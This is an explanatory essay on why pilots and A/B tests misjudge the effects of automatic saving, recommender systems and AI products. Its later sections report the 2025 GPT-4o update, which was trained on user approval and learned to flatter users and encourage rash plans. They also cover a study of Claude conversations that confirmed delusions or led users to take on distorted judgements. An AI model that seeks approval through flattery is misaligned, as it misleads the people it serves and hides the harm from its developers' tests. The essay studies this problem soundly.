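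Madrian and Shea also saw a drawback. Many people stayed at the default contribution rate and in the default fund, though few employees hired earlier had chosen either. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) points out that an earlier version of the paper included simulations in which automatic enrolment could lower total savings after only a few years. People who would have chosen a higher rate might stay at the default rate.

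In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the early gain lasts. Some of them had helped pioneer research on automatic saving. They studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both between 2005 and 2011. At each company they compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, about 118,000 employees in all. When they projected from the first year using the assumptions of earlier studies, they estimated that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% when they included what happened later. It was also 0.6% for the four companies that introduced automatic enrolment alone.

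### Where the other two percentage points went

The comparison group catches up, because people who have to sign up for themselves often do so eventually. In one example in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, the share of workers hired before automatic enrolment who were saving rose from about 25% after one month to about 80% after 20 months. At one of the companies that Choi and colleagues studied, automatically enrolled employees' total contributions were higher by 2.3% of income at the deadline for opting out. By the end of the first year, the gap was 0.6%.

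Many people also change jobs. At the nine companies, between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years. Some lost part or all of their employer's contributions, because many plans let workers keep this money only after a certain time in the job, often three years. At one company, about a fifth of new employees had left before automatic enrolment began, four months after they joined.

People who leave a job can also take their savings as cash, and those in the study withdrew 42% of the money. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 without asking, and almost all the money in those accounts left the retirement system.

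To combine these effects, Choi and colleagues calculated an equivalent constant contribution rate. This is the share of salary that a worker would have to pay in every month, with no employer match and no withdrawals, to reach the same final balance. With returns of 5% a year, it is

c = 12 × b × (r − 1) ÷ (rᵀ − 1)

Here b is the final balance as a fraction of annual salary, T is the number of months in the job, and r is the monthly growth factor, 1.05 to the power of 1/12.

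An invented example shows how quickly a gain can disappear. A woman earning $40,000 joins a company that automatically puts 3% of her salary into a 401(k) and adds another 1.5% itself. A man on the same salary joined a year earlier, when employees had to sign up themselves. Six months after each of them started, total contributions are 4.5% of salary for her and zero for him.

But after nine months he signs up at 4%. Both leave after two years, too early to keep the employer's money. She has contributed $2,400 and he has contributed $2,000. Each withdraws 40% in cash, leaving $1,440 in her account and $1,200 in his, ignoring investment returns. The $240 difference is 0.3% of salary over the two years. A researcher who measured saving after six months would have been right about that month but overstated the lasting gain fifteenfold.

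The 0.6% estimate also has weaknesses. Only nine of the 86 policy changes that Choi and colleagues identified met their conditions for inclusion, and they warn that a larger, more representative sample could give a different answer. They also assume that people who change jobs will behave the same way in their next job, and that the new employer will have the same plan.

The measure correctly counts a cash withdrawal as a complete loss to retirement saving, but the money may have helped someone pay the rent between jobs. On the other hand, it ignores borrowing. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the pension savings created by automatic enrolment, though enrolled people were also less likely to get into financial distress.

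### People who never chose to take part

Choi and colleagues compare everyone hired before their company adopted automatic enrolment with everyone hired afterwards, including people who opted out or never thought about saving. Their result therefore covers the reluctant and indifferent employees at those companies, whom volunteer studies leave out.

These employees also help explain why the effect is small. A default changes behaviour most among people with little desire to save, and they have the least reason to keep the money in their accounts. Choi and colleagues found that people with similar balances withdrew similar shares whether or not their employer had enrolled them automatically. But automatic enrolment created many small accounts, which people tend to cash out, so the average share withdrawn was 9 percentage points higher among automatically enrolled employees.

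Some of these savers may have been better off outside the plan. An employer could enrol a worker without her asking and, if she left with $800 in her account, cash it out without her consent. Unless she moved the money into another retirement account within 60 days, she would owe income tax on it and, if she was under 59½, usually a 10% penalty.

Supporters of defaults can reply that most people want to save but don't get around to signing up. The gradual enrollment of workers over 20 months is some evidence for this. A default also leaves people free to opt out, and it helps those who would benefit from saving but would never fill in a form.

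But a low opt-out rate doesn't show that people approve of what the default does to them. At one of the companies, where the default contribution rate was only 2% of salary, participation rose by 72 percentage points and the share of employees saving at exactly that rate rose by 68. Nearly all the additional savers contributed the amount their employer had picked.

If a phone maker switched on a life-managing AI for all its customers, the users would include people who would never have joined a pilot. Many would probably keep the initial settings for spending and data access. The company could measure the AI's effect on them by switching it on at different times for different customers, but it could not treat continued use as evidence that they wanted the AI.

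### Which early results lasted

Participation did jump, but this increased saving much less than researchers had projected. The effect on saving is still positive, as the researchers told NBC San Diego in 2024.

Automatic yearly increases did worse. An early study reported that about 85% of people accepted these increases when they were the default. But for all except one of the plans, the researchers could check only whether people had opted out before the first increase was due, not whether their contributions rose. In a wider sample of 21 companies, Choi and colleagues found that contributions rose for only 43% of people at the first scheduled increase, 36% at the second and 29% at the third. Acceptance was higher in plans run by Vanguard, at about 60%. Even at rates that high, adding automatic increases to automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.9% of income.

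The improvement in Vanguard clients' portfolios seems to have lasted longer. In their 2020 draft, Rossi and Utkus still found better risk-adjusted returns after 36 months, the longest period they could observe. Automatic trading probably helps, because the service restores a portfolio that has drifted too far from its plan without the client having to do anything. But some clients might have moved into index funds on their own within three years. Choi and colleagues could see people catching up in this way because they tracked employees who had not been automatically enrolled, whereas Rossi and Utkus mainly compared each client's portfolio before and after joining.

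Digit failed to keep its promise of no overdrafts. It is less clear whether its customers ended up with more savings. In 2015 the Financial Health Network credited the app with helping users save 3–5% of their income, but that figure doesn't account for later withdrawals or what users would have saved without the app. It therefore isn't comparable to the 0.6% that Choi and colleagues found for automatic retirement saving.

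## Recommender systems tested on a few users and released to all

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, podcasts or products to show each person. Companies usually test changes to it on randomly chosen users, which removes most of the volunteer bias that affected the wellness programme and the AI browser. The main remaining problem is interference between users. Unlike a saver's transfers, which hardly affect other savers' accounts, a viewer's clicks help decide what other viewers see.

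### How a recommender learns

When someone opens a short-video app, the software first narrows a huge catalogue to a shortlist. It predicts how likely the viewer is to finish, like or share each video on the list, and shows the one with the best score. It then records what the viewer does, and later versions of the model are trained on those records along with everyone else's. If a woman finishes a video about sourdough, she and people with similar histories become slightly more likely to be shown bread videos.

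A recommender learns little about how much people like things it rarely shows them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign on a large short-video platform meant to get people to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that it recommended more of them once the campaign revealed this.

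### What an A/B test measures

In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a new version of a product and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI ran such a test on the ChatGPT update that the next section describes. If a share *p* of users gets the new version, the test estimates the average of Y(1,*p*) − Y(0,*p*). The company wants the full-deployment effect, the average of Y(1,1) − Y(0,0). Subtracting the first from the second leaves

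Error = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,*p*)] + [Y(0,*p*) − Y(0,0)]

The first bracket is the extra change for people with the new version once everyone else has it too. The second is the change that has already reached people with the old version, which the test wrongly includes in the baseline.

Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, simulated social networks of up to a billion users who post more when their friends do. Suppose a new feature makes each person post 5% more, and friends' reactions to one another would double that to 10% at full release. If 10% of users get the feature in a test, they post 5.5% more, and everyone else posts 0.5% more because a few of their friends have it. The test measures the difference, 5%, which is half the effect at full release.

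A bigger test doesn't help. With half of all users in the test, the two figures become 2.5% and 7.5%, and the difference is still 5%. A longer test doesn't help either, because the friends' reactions affect both groups equally and cancel out. If people influence each other more strongly, the measured difference can be as little as a tenth of the effect.

The same data offer a better estimate, though. The average over all users, with or without the feature, rises by 1% when a tenth of them have it and by 5% when half do, so the rise would be 10% for everyone if the trend continued. A company can track this average as it widens a release, but it then has to separate the effect of the feature from everything else that changed in the meantime. Real users' reactions also may not grow in proportion to the share who have the feature.

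### Shared data, creators and popularity

On most platforms the two groups in a test also train the same model. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. Brennan and colleagues examined a test on a large recommender that showed users in some countries more new content. Viewers in the other countries kept the old algorithm, but those whose tastes overlapped most with the treated countries also began to watch more new content, probably because the model had learned from the treated countries which new items were good. The evidence is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully rigorous.

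Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win the test. For example, one restaurant recommender might always suggest the restaurant with the best record so far, while another sometimes sends people to unknown ones. On its own, the first may settle on a mediocre restaurant and never find a better one. In a test with pooled data, it uses the second's discoveries without sending its own users to untried restaurants that may be bad, so it looks better. Once the first is released to everyone, the second is no longer there to make those discoveries.

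Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove a version of this in a simplified mathematical setting. They also show that the test still picks the better algorithm when the other is worse because it explores too much. They suggest treating it as a warning sign if results across all users get worse as more users are given the apparent winner.

Creators and sellers add another delay, since few of them will change their work for 1% of the audience. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, give an example in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. Roblox introduced a new format for the small images that advertise content. A/B tests before each of two launches found no significant effect, but the company saw improvements after both. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators had redesigned their images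 to suit the format. They give no figures, and something else may have changed around each launch, so the example only illustrates how such a delay could arise.

Popularity works in a similar way. In an invented example, a video needs 10,000 likes in a day to join a trending list. It would get 4,000 with all users on the old algorithm and 20,000 with all users on a new one. In a test of the new algorithm on 1% of users, it gets 200 likes from them and 3,960 from everyone else, so it never trends. The test therefore can't show what happens once the list brings the video more viewers.

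### A test that got the direction wrong

In most of these examples, a new version looks weaker than it is. Competition for attention can make it look stronger, and researchers have measured this effect at Weixin Channels, the short-video service inside China's largest messaging app, where creators pay to promote their videos. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a new algorithm for choosing which promoted video a viewer sees in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*.

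The researchers split viewers and creators at random into three equal parts and let viewers see only videos by creators in their own part. In the first part they ran an ordinary test, with half the creators under the new algorithm and half under the old. The second part used only the new algorithm and the third only the old one. Comparing the second and third parts gave a benchmark in which videos under different algorithms never competed. The experiment lasted eight days in 2024 and covered about a million videos. All three outcomes concern how viewers engaged with the videos, but the company keeps the exact definitions confidential.

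| Outcome | Ordinary comparison | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant increase | No clear effect |
| 2 | Significant increase | Significant decrease |
| 3 | Increase | Increase |

On the second outcome, a company that relied on the ordinary test would have replaced its algorithm with a worse one.

In the ordinary test, videos under the new algorithm made up half of the total but received 56% of the showings, or 27% more per video than the others (56 ÷ 44). But each slot holds one video, so if every creator had the new algorithm, the average video would be shown no more often than before. The two sets of videos also reached different viewers, who differed by 7% to 9% on traits that predict engagement. Similarly, in a pilot of AI shopping agents, the shops that the agents favour could gain customers even if total sales stayed flat.

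Errors like the one at Weixin occur elsewhere too. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and Peng, 2023) reports that standard estimates at Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, can be wrong by about as much as the effect they are meant to measure.

Zhan and colleagues also found a less demanding remedy than splitting the market. They trained a model to predict which of about 15 candidate videos would be chosen for each slot, given which algorithm scored each one. They then used the model to calculate what would happen if the new algorithm scored all of them. On the ordinary test's data, this method agreed with the benchmark on all three outcomes. It covers only short-run competition between existing videos, so it would miss the effects of creators later changing what they make.

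Even the benchmark describes a platform a third of the normal size, and a platform's size affects how long people watch. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a large short-video platform. Every group used the same existing algorithm, and the groups differed only in how many creators' new posts they could see. Viewers limited to 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on new posts than viewers who had 70%. A smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, spent 29.8% less.

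These losses affected only new posts, and the effect on people's whole feeds was about a tenth as large. If a company walls off both sides of a test equally, most of the loss cancels out of the comparison, but the company then tests its new algorithm on a poorer version of the platform than the one the algorithm will run on after release. Shen and colleagues calculate that each side would need 47% of all viewers and creators to keep the loss of viewing time on new posts to 5%, so only one such test could run at a time.

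### One person's variety and everyone's

Kashmir Hill suspected that AI was steering her towards average tastes, but she couldn't test this from her own choices. Researchers who study recommenders have the data to test it, and they distinguish individual diversity (how varied one person's choices are) from population diversity (how varied everyone's choices are when pooled). *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) showed in theory that individual diversity can rise while population diversity falls, because a recommender can push people towards products that are new to them but the same for everyone.

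Here is an invented case with four podcast listeners, each of whom divides their time equally among the shows listed.

| Listener | Before recommendations | After recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Chess, sailing | Chess, daily news, true crime |
| Ben | Opera, gardening | Opera, daily news, true crime |
| Chloe | Rugby, physics | Rugby, daily news, true crime |
| Dev | Cooking, trains | Cooking, daily news, true crime |

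All four now follow three shows instead of two, so each could truthfully say the app had broadened their tastes. But the group now follows six shows instead of eight, and two of those account for two-thirds of all listening. Two listeners picked at random would now be hearing the same show 22% of the time, up from 0%. The sailing, gardening, physics and train podcasts have each lost their only listener, which you couldn't tell from any one person's history.

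Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, looked for this pattern in a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with about 1.1 million users and 82,000 products. The recommendations showed shoppers what other customers had bought or viewed. They reduced the diversity of total sales compared with no recommendations, and those based on purchases reduced it more than those based on views. The diversity of what each shopper bought did not always fall, and could even rise, because people explored but often explored the same products.

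Niche products sold more than before, but they lost market share because sales of popular products grew faster. If niche sales rise from 100 to 110 while popular sales rise from 900 to 1,100, the niche share drops from 10% to about 9%. A small seller looking at her own accounts would see the higher sales but not the lower share.

The Spotify experiment found the reverse. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of recommending podcasts to about 900,000 users in 17 countries. One group saw podcasts chosen to match their music listening, and the other saw the podcasts most popular with their demographic group. Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams per user by about 29%. They also reduced individual diversity by 11.5% and raised population diversity by 6%, meaning that people listened to a narrower range of podcasts but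 differed more from one another in what they listened to.

The two studies found opposite effects on population diversity, which fell at the retailer and rose at Spotify, and their results for individual diversity also differed in direction. Much of this probably comes from the comparison each study used. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none, while Spotify compared personalised recommendations with a list of hits, which already pushes people towards the same shows. Personalised suggestions could easily produce more variety than a list of hits and less than no recommendations at all. The systems also used different information. Spotify's could draw on each person's music, while the retailer's relied on what other shoppers had done.

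An A/B test can also give a wrong estimate of population diversity. If recommendations turn a product into a hit, shoppers in the comparison group may hear of it and buy it too, so the two groups differ less than a world with recommendations would differ from one without them. At Spotify, personalised podcast recommendations also changed what people played in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. A company that checked only the recommendations themselves would have missed some of the effect.

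The choice of comparison matters just as much for life-managing AI. An agent that picks restaurants may make a city's dinners more varied than a "top ten" list would, but less varied than if people found restaurants by walking around. A pilot could easily record both kinds of diversity, because this requires only a list of who chose what.

### Keeping an app and wishing it away

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people can freely choose a product and still be worse off because it exists. The researchers first measured how much college students would have to be paid to deactivate a TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while others kept theirs. Economists often use this amount to measure what a free product is worth to its users. The researchers then asked what it would be worth to each student if everyone, including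 that student, deactivated.

| Average valuation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| What a non-user would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

TikTok was worth $59 a month to its average user in the study by the usual measure, but by the second measure its existence left the average user $28 worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off without the platform. Because the Instagram share is below half, the average loss of $10 among its users doesn't mean that most of them wanted it gone.

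The two answers are consistent because they compare life with TikTok to different alternatives. If a typical user's present situation, Y(1,1), is set at zero, being the only one to quit, Y(0,1), is $59 worse, and a world where nobody uses TikTok, Y(0,0), is $28 better. The individual effect is therefore +$59 and the full-deployment effect is −$28. The invented town showed the same pattern, since every resident was right to keep an agent that had reduced the town's free time.

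A student without TikTok is $87 worse off when everyone else has it than when nobody does, which is the gap between Y(0,0) and Y(0,1). The student misses jokes and plans, and fears missing more. Using the app avoids $59 of that loss, so the student's wish to keep it is sincere. But the loss exists only because other people use the app. Similarly, someone whose colleagues all answer email at midnight may be very attached to a phone that lets her do the same, and still prefer an office where nobody did.

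High retention and willingness to pay are therefore weak evidence that a product has made its users better off. In this kind of trap, people keep using the product because being the only one to leave is so unpleasant, and non-users would have paid the most to end it.

The dollar figures warrant caution, although the researchers attached real incentives to the answers, which makes them better than an ordinary opinion poll. Getting everyone off TikTok is much harder than paying one student to leave, so some students may have treated the second question as hypothetical. Complaining about social media is also respectable, and a student who doubts that everyone will leave can offer $28 towards it at little risk.

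The length of the break matters too. Students might enjoy four weeks off together as a holiday without wanting the platforms gone for good. If only TikTok closed, many students would presumably spend more time on Instagram, and some of the benefit would disappear.

Weak self-control is a simpler explanation and may well contribute to the difference between the two answers, but it can't easily explain that difference on its own. Students who knew they wasted time on these apps and only wanted help to stop could have got that help by leaving the apps on their own, and would not have asked for $59 to do so.

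Students are also an unusual group, because they live close together, are similar in age and share a social life that runs partly through these apps. A retired man who uses TikTok for recipes would lose no invitations by leaving and gain nothing if his neighbours left too, so the two measures might be nearly the same for him. The version of the study published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025 reports the same reversal, from positive welfare on the standard measure to negative welfare when the measure includes effects on non-users. But both versions come from the same project, so the later one isn't an independent replication.

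A company could ask the users of an AI agent both questions: how much they would want to be paid to give it up alone, and how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for nobody to have one. Their answers would be harder to trust than the students', because students in 2023 knew what life was like when nearly everyone around them used TikTok or Instagram. Few people have a personal agent yet, so Muse users would have to guess what life would be like if nearly everyone had one.

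## The ChatGPT update that passed its user tests

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users who tried the new version in an earlier A/B test had liked it. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it, because the chatbot had begun to flatter people, encourage rash plans and feed their anger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published four days after the release.

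The test measured whether people liked the chatbot, and they did. The failure had little to do with volunteer bias or with the interference between users that distorts tests of recommender systems.

### What changed in training

Developers refine a language model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

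According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's replies and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

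An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Someone asks whether to put their savings into a café. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on likely approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The ranking reverses when the main signal's share drops below 62.5%, so a small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns to do.

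### The tests and the decision to launch

Before a launch, OpenAI runs each model through fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations. The results for this update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations the company used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The A/B test recorded thumbs up and down, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

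Kashmir Hill, who had let AI make her decisions for a week in 2024, later investigated the update with a colleague. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four of the employees said users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back every day.

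OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the unease of a few experts.

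### Release and rollback

Complaints began almost at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, from late March, also had the problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. An A/B test usually compares a new version only with the current one, so a company could release a series of updates, each slightly more flattering than the last, and every one could pass. To notice the drift, the company would also have to compare new versions with a much older one or with a fixed standard.

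It isn't clear why the public reaction was so different from the test result. People who complain online may not be typical users, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives users' ratings from after the release, so most users may have kept liking the update. When the company replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August, some people said they felt they had lost a friend. But some users may also have changed their minds after the release, when they could see online the replies other people got. A woman who is told her plan is brilliant cannot tell from her own chat that the bot says this to everybody.

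### Why approval misled OpenAI

OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for replies that earned a thumbs up, and the A/B test then checked much the same thing: whether the new version pleased users. A model that had learned to please users would pass this test even if it had not learned to help them.

The timing of the feedback made this worse. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users can rate a reply within seconds, but if it encourages them to quit their job, they may need months to find out whether quitting was wise.

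Daily return visits are not a much better measure. In an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a company can't assume that a rise in use is good for its users.

Ratings are still useful, especially bad ones. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up can mean the reply was helpful or just pleasant to read.

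The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before launch. An alpha phase would bring back volunteer bias, but the volunteers could explain what bothers them, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

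OpenAI had also misjudged what people were using ChatGPT for. It wrote that people had used it for deeply personal advice much less a year earlier, and that such advice had not been a primary focus. Makers of life-managing AI can expect the same problem, because people will hand over new kinds of decisions after the tests end.

### Conversations that weaken people's own judgement

Anthropic's chatbot Claude has similar rating buttons, which let researchers compare users' ratings with what happened in their conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns.

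They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, to hand over their moral judgements, or to hand over actions that depend on their values. They called these risks reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
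| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that called every moderate case mild would meet it, so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

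They are also rates of risk, and most of these conversations may have done no harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. These figures are probably too low, since few people go back to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out.

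To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. They did so less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but still more often than average when they seemed to have taken on false beliefs.

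The drop in ratings among people with regrets is partly circular, because the researchers often identified those cases by the regret itself. The result for false beliefs doesn't have this weakness, because people who had been misled generally didn't know it and so had no reason to complain.

None of this proves that people prefer bad advice. Users who press a rating button may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A firm answer can also be right, since someone who asks whether a partner's behaviour is abusive, and is told that it is, may be in danger. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

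The study does show that high approval fails to screen out risky conversations. A second experiment found much the same with a preference model, software that stands in for users by predicting which of several replies is better. Developers use such models to train chatbots. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, and collected 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that a standard preference model scored highest barely changed the share of harmful replies.

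### Satisfaction as a test for an agent

By this classification, a life-managing AI could look dangerous even when it worked as advertised. Handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe potential for action distortion, and that is largely what Muse and Dots are for. Sharma and colleagues exempt technical and low-stakes tasks, and they consider delegation harmful only if the result conflicts with the person's own values. So moving a dental appointment is not a concern, but writing to a user's ex-husband might be.

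Satisfaction is a reasonable test for the appointment, because the user knows whether the new time suits her. It is a poor test for the letter, because she approves the draft before her ex-husband has replied and may never find out if the agent misread his motives. A month later, a company could show her a list of what the agent had done and ask her again, this time whether she would make the same decisions herself. That would catch many regrets, but somebody else would have to check her beliefs against the facts to find the false ones.

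Average ratings can also fail to show the benefit of a safety feature. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggested that the feature did not spoil ordinary conversations, which was what the company wanted to check. But the feature matters only in a tiny share of chats, so these ratings could not show whether it protected anyone.

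### The rule of three

Even a pilot that measures the right outcome can miss a harm because it has too few people. Hill's 100 decisions without a terrible mistake were compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and the same calculation works for *n* people if each has the same independent chance *p* of suffering a harm. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution of

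(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of *n* people experience a harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

Project Deal, the office market run by agents, had 69 participants. Even if a particular harm had affected none of them, the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 3/69, or about 4.3%. Among 10 million people, roughly the number who had set up Muse by October 2026, that rate would mean about 430,000 people harmed, though the true number might be zero.

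That limit also assumes that the participants resemble later users and that the researchers notice every case. If people at risk are half as likely as others to volunteer, the limit for the population rises to about 8%. If researchers also notice only half of the cases, it rises to about 16%. A test that doesn't look for a harm sets no limit on how common that harm could be, however many people take part. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress when it ran its A/B test, so the test set no limit on those harms.

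Following a few people for longer can't replace studying more people. A woman who uses an agent for a year without a disaster can put an upper limit of about 6% (3/52) on her own weekly risk, if that risk stays constant. But her year is very weak evidence about anyone else's risk. Suppose one person in 1,000 is prone to delusions that an AI could worsen, and the other 999 face no such risk. Then 999 of 1,000 diarists could truthfully report a safe year, and most could keep doing so for decades.

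### How many people are in crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for cases that arose throughout the spring and summer. The cases also can't be used to estimate a rate, because reporters hear about only some of them.

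OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the best available source for rates. The company estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

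A pilot would need *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person in a given week, where *p* is the share of users who show the signs that week. This works out to about 4,280 people for signs of psychosis or mania and about 2,000 for signs of suicidal planning. Most pilots of AI agents are far smaller.

Finding one case would not show that the AI had caused it, since people also have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots. OpenAI's rates indicate how many users may be in trouble, but without a comparison group they can't show how many of them ChatGPT has made worse. Suppose 0.07% of people would show signs of psychosis in any week without an agent, and using one doubled that to 0.14%. Researchers would need about 34,000 people with the agent and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the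 usual 5% significance level. To detect an increase of a tenth, to 0.077%, they would need about 2.4 million in each group.

A pilot can't recruit that many people, but an A/B test can include them. One per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been 5 million people. OpenAI says only that its test involved a small number of users, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could look for rare harms in its A/B tests if it chose the warning signs beforehand. It would also need a rule for stopping early, because waiting for enough breakdowns to reach statistical significance would be indefensible.

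Rare cases are hard to count. For example, if 700 of a million users were in crisis, software that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and 999 incorrectly. The apparent rate would be 0.16%, more than double the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. Weekly rates also don't show how many people are affected over a year. The 0.07% could be the same people every week, or different people each time, in which case the yearly figure would approach 3.6%.

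No newer rates have appeared. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but didn't update the percentages. If the old rates still applied to the 1.2 billion weekly users of December 2026, they would mean about 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning. These numbers are guesses, because the model and its users have changed since the rates were measured.

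Harm depends on how the chatbot replies as well as on who is using it. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health. According to its automated grading, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. Because the cases were so hard, the 27% doesn't describe everyday performance, but the gap shows how much room for improvement remained in a model already released to the public.

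A trial can't easily screen for the people most at risk either. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. That share depends partly on which patients the centre treats, but asking these patients about past episodes would not have identified them, because they hadn't had any.

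### Watching a medicine after approval

Drug regulators expect trials to miss rare side effects. For long-term medicines, international guidelines suggest testing about 1,500 people before approval, including 100 for a full year. By the rule of three, a reaction that affects one person in 500 could still fail to appear among those 1,500 people. Regulators therefore keep watching for side effects after the drug goes on sale.

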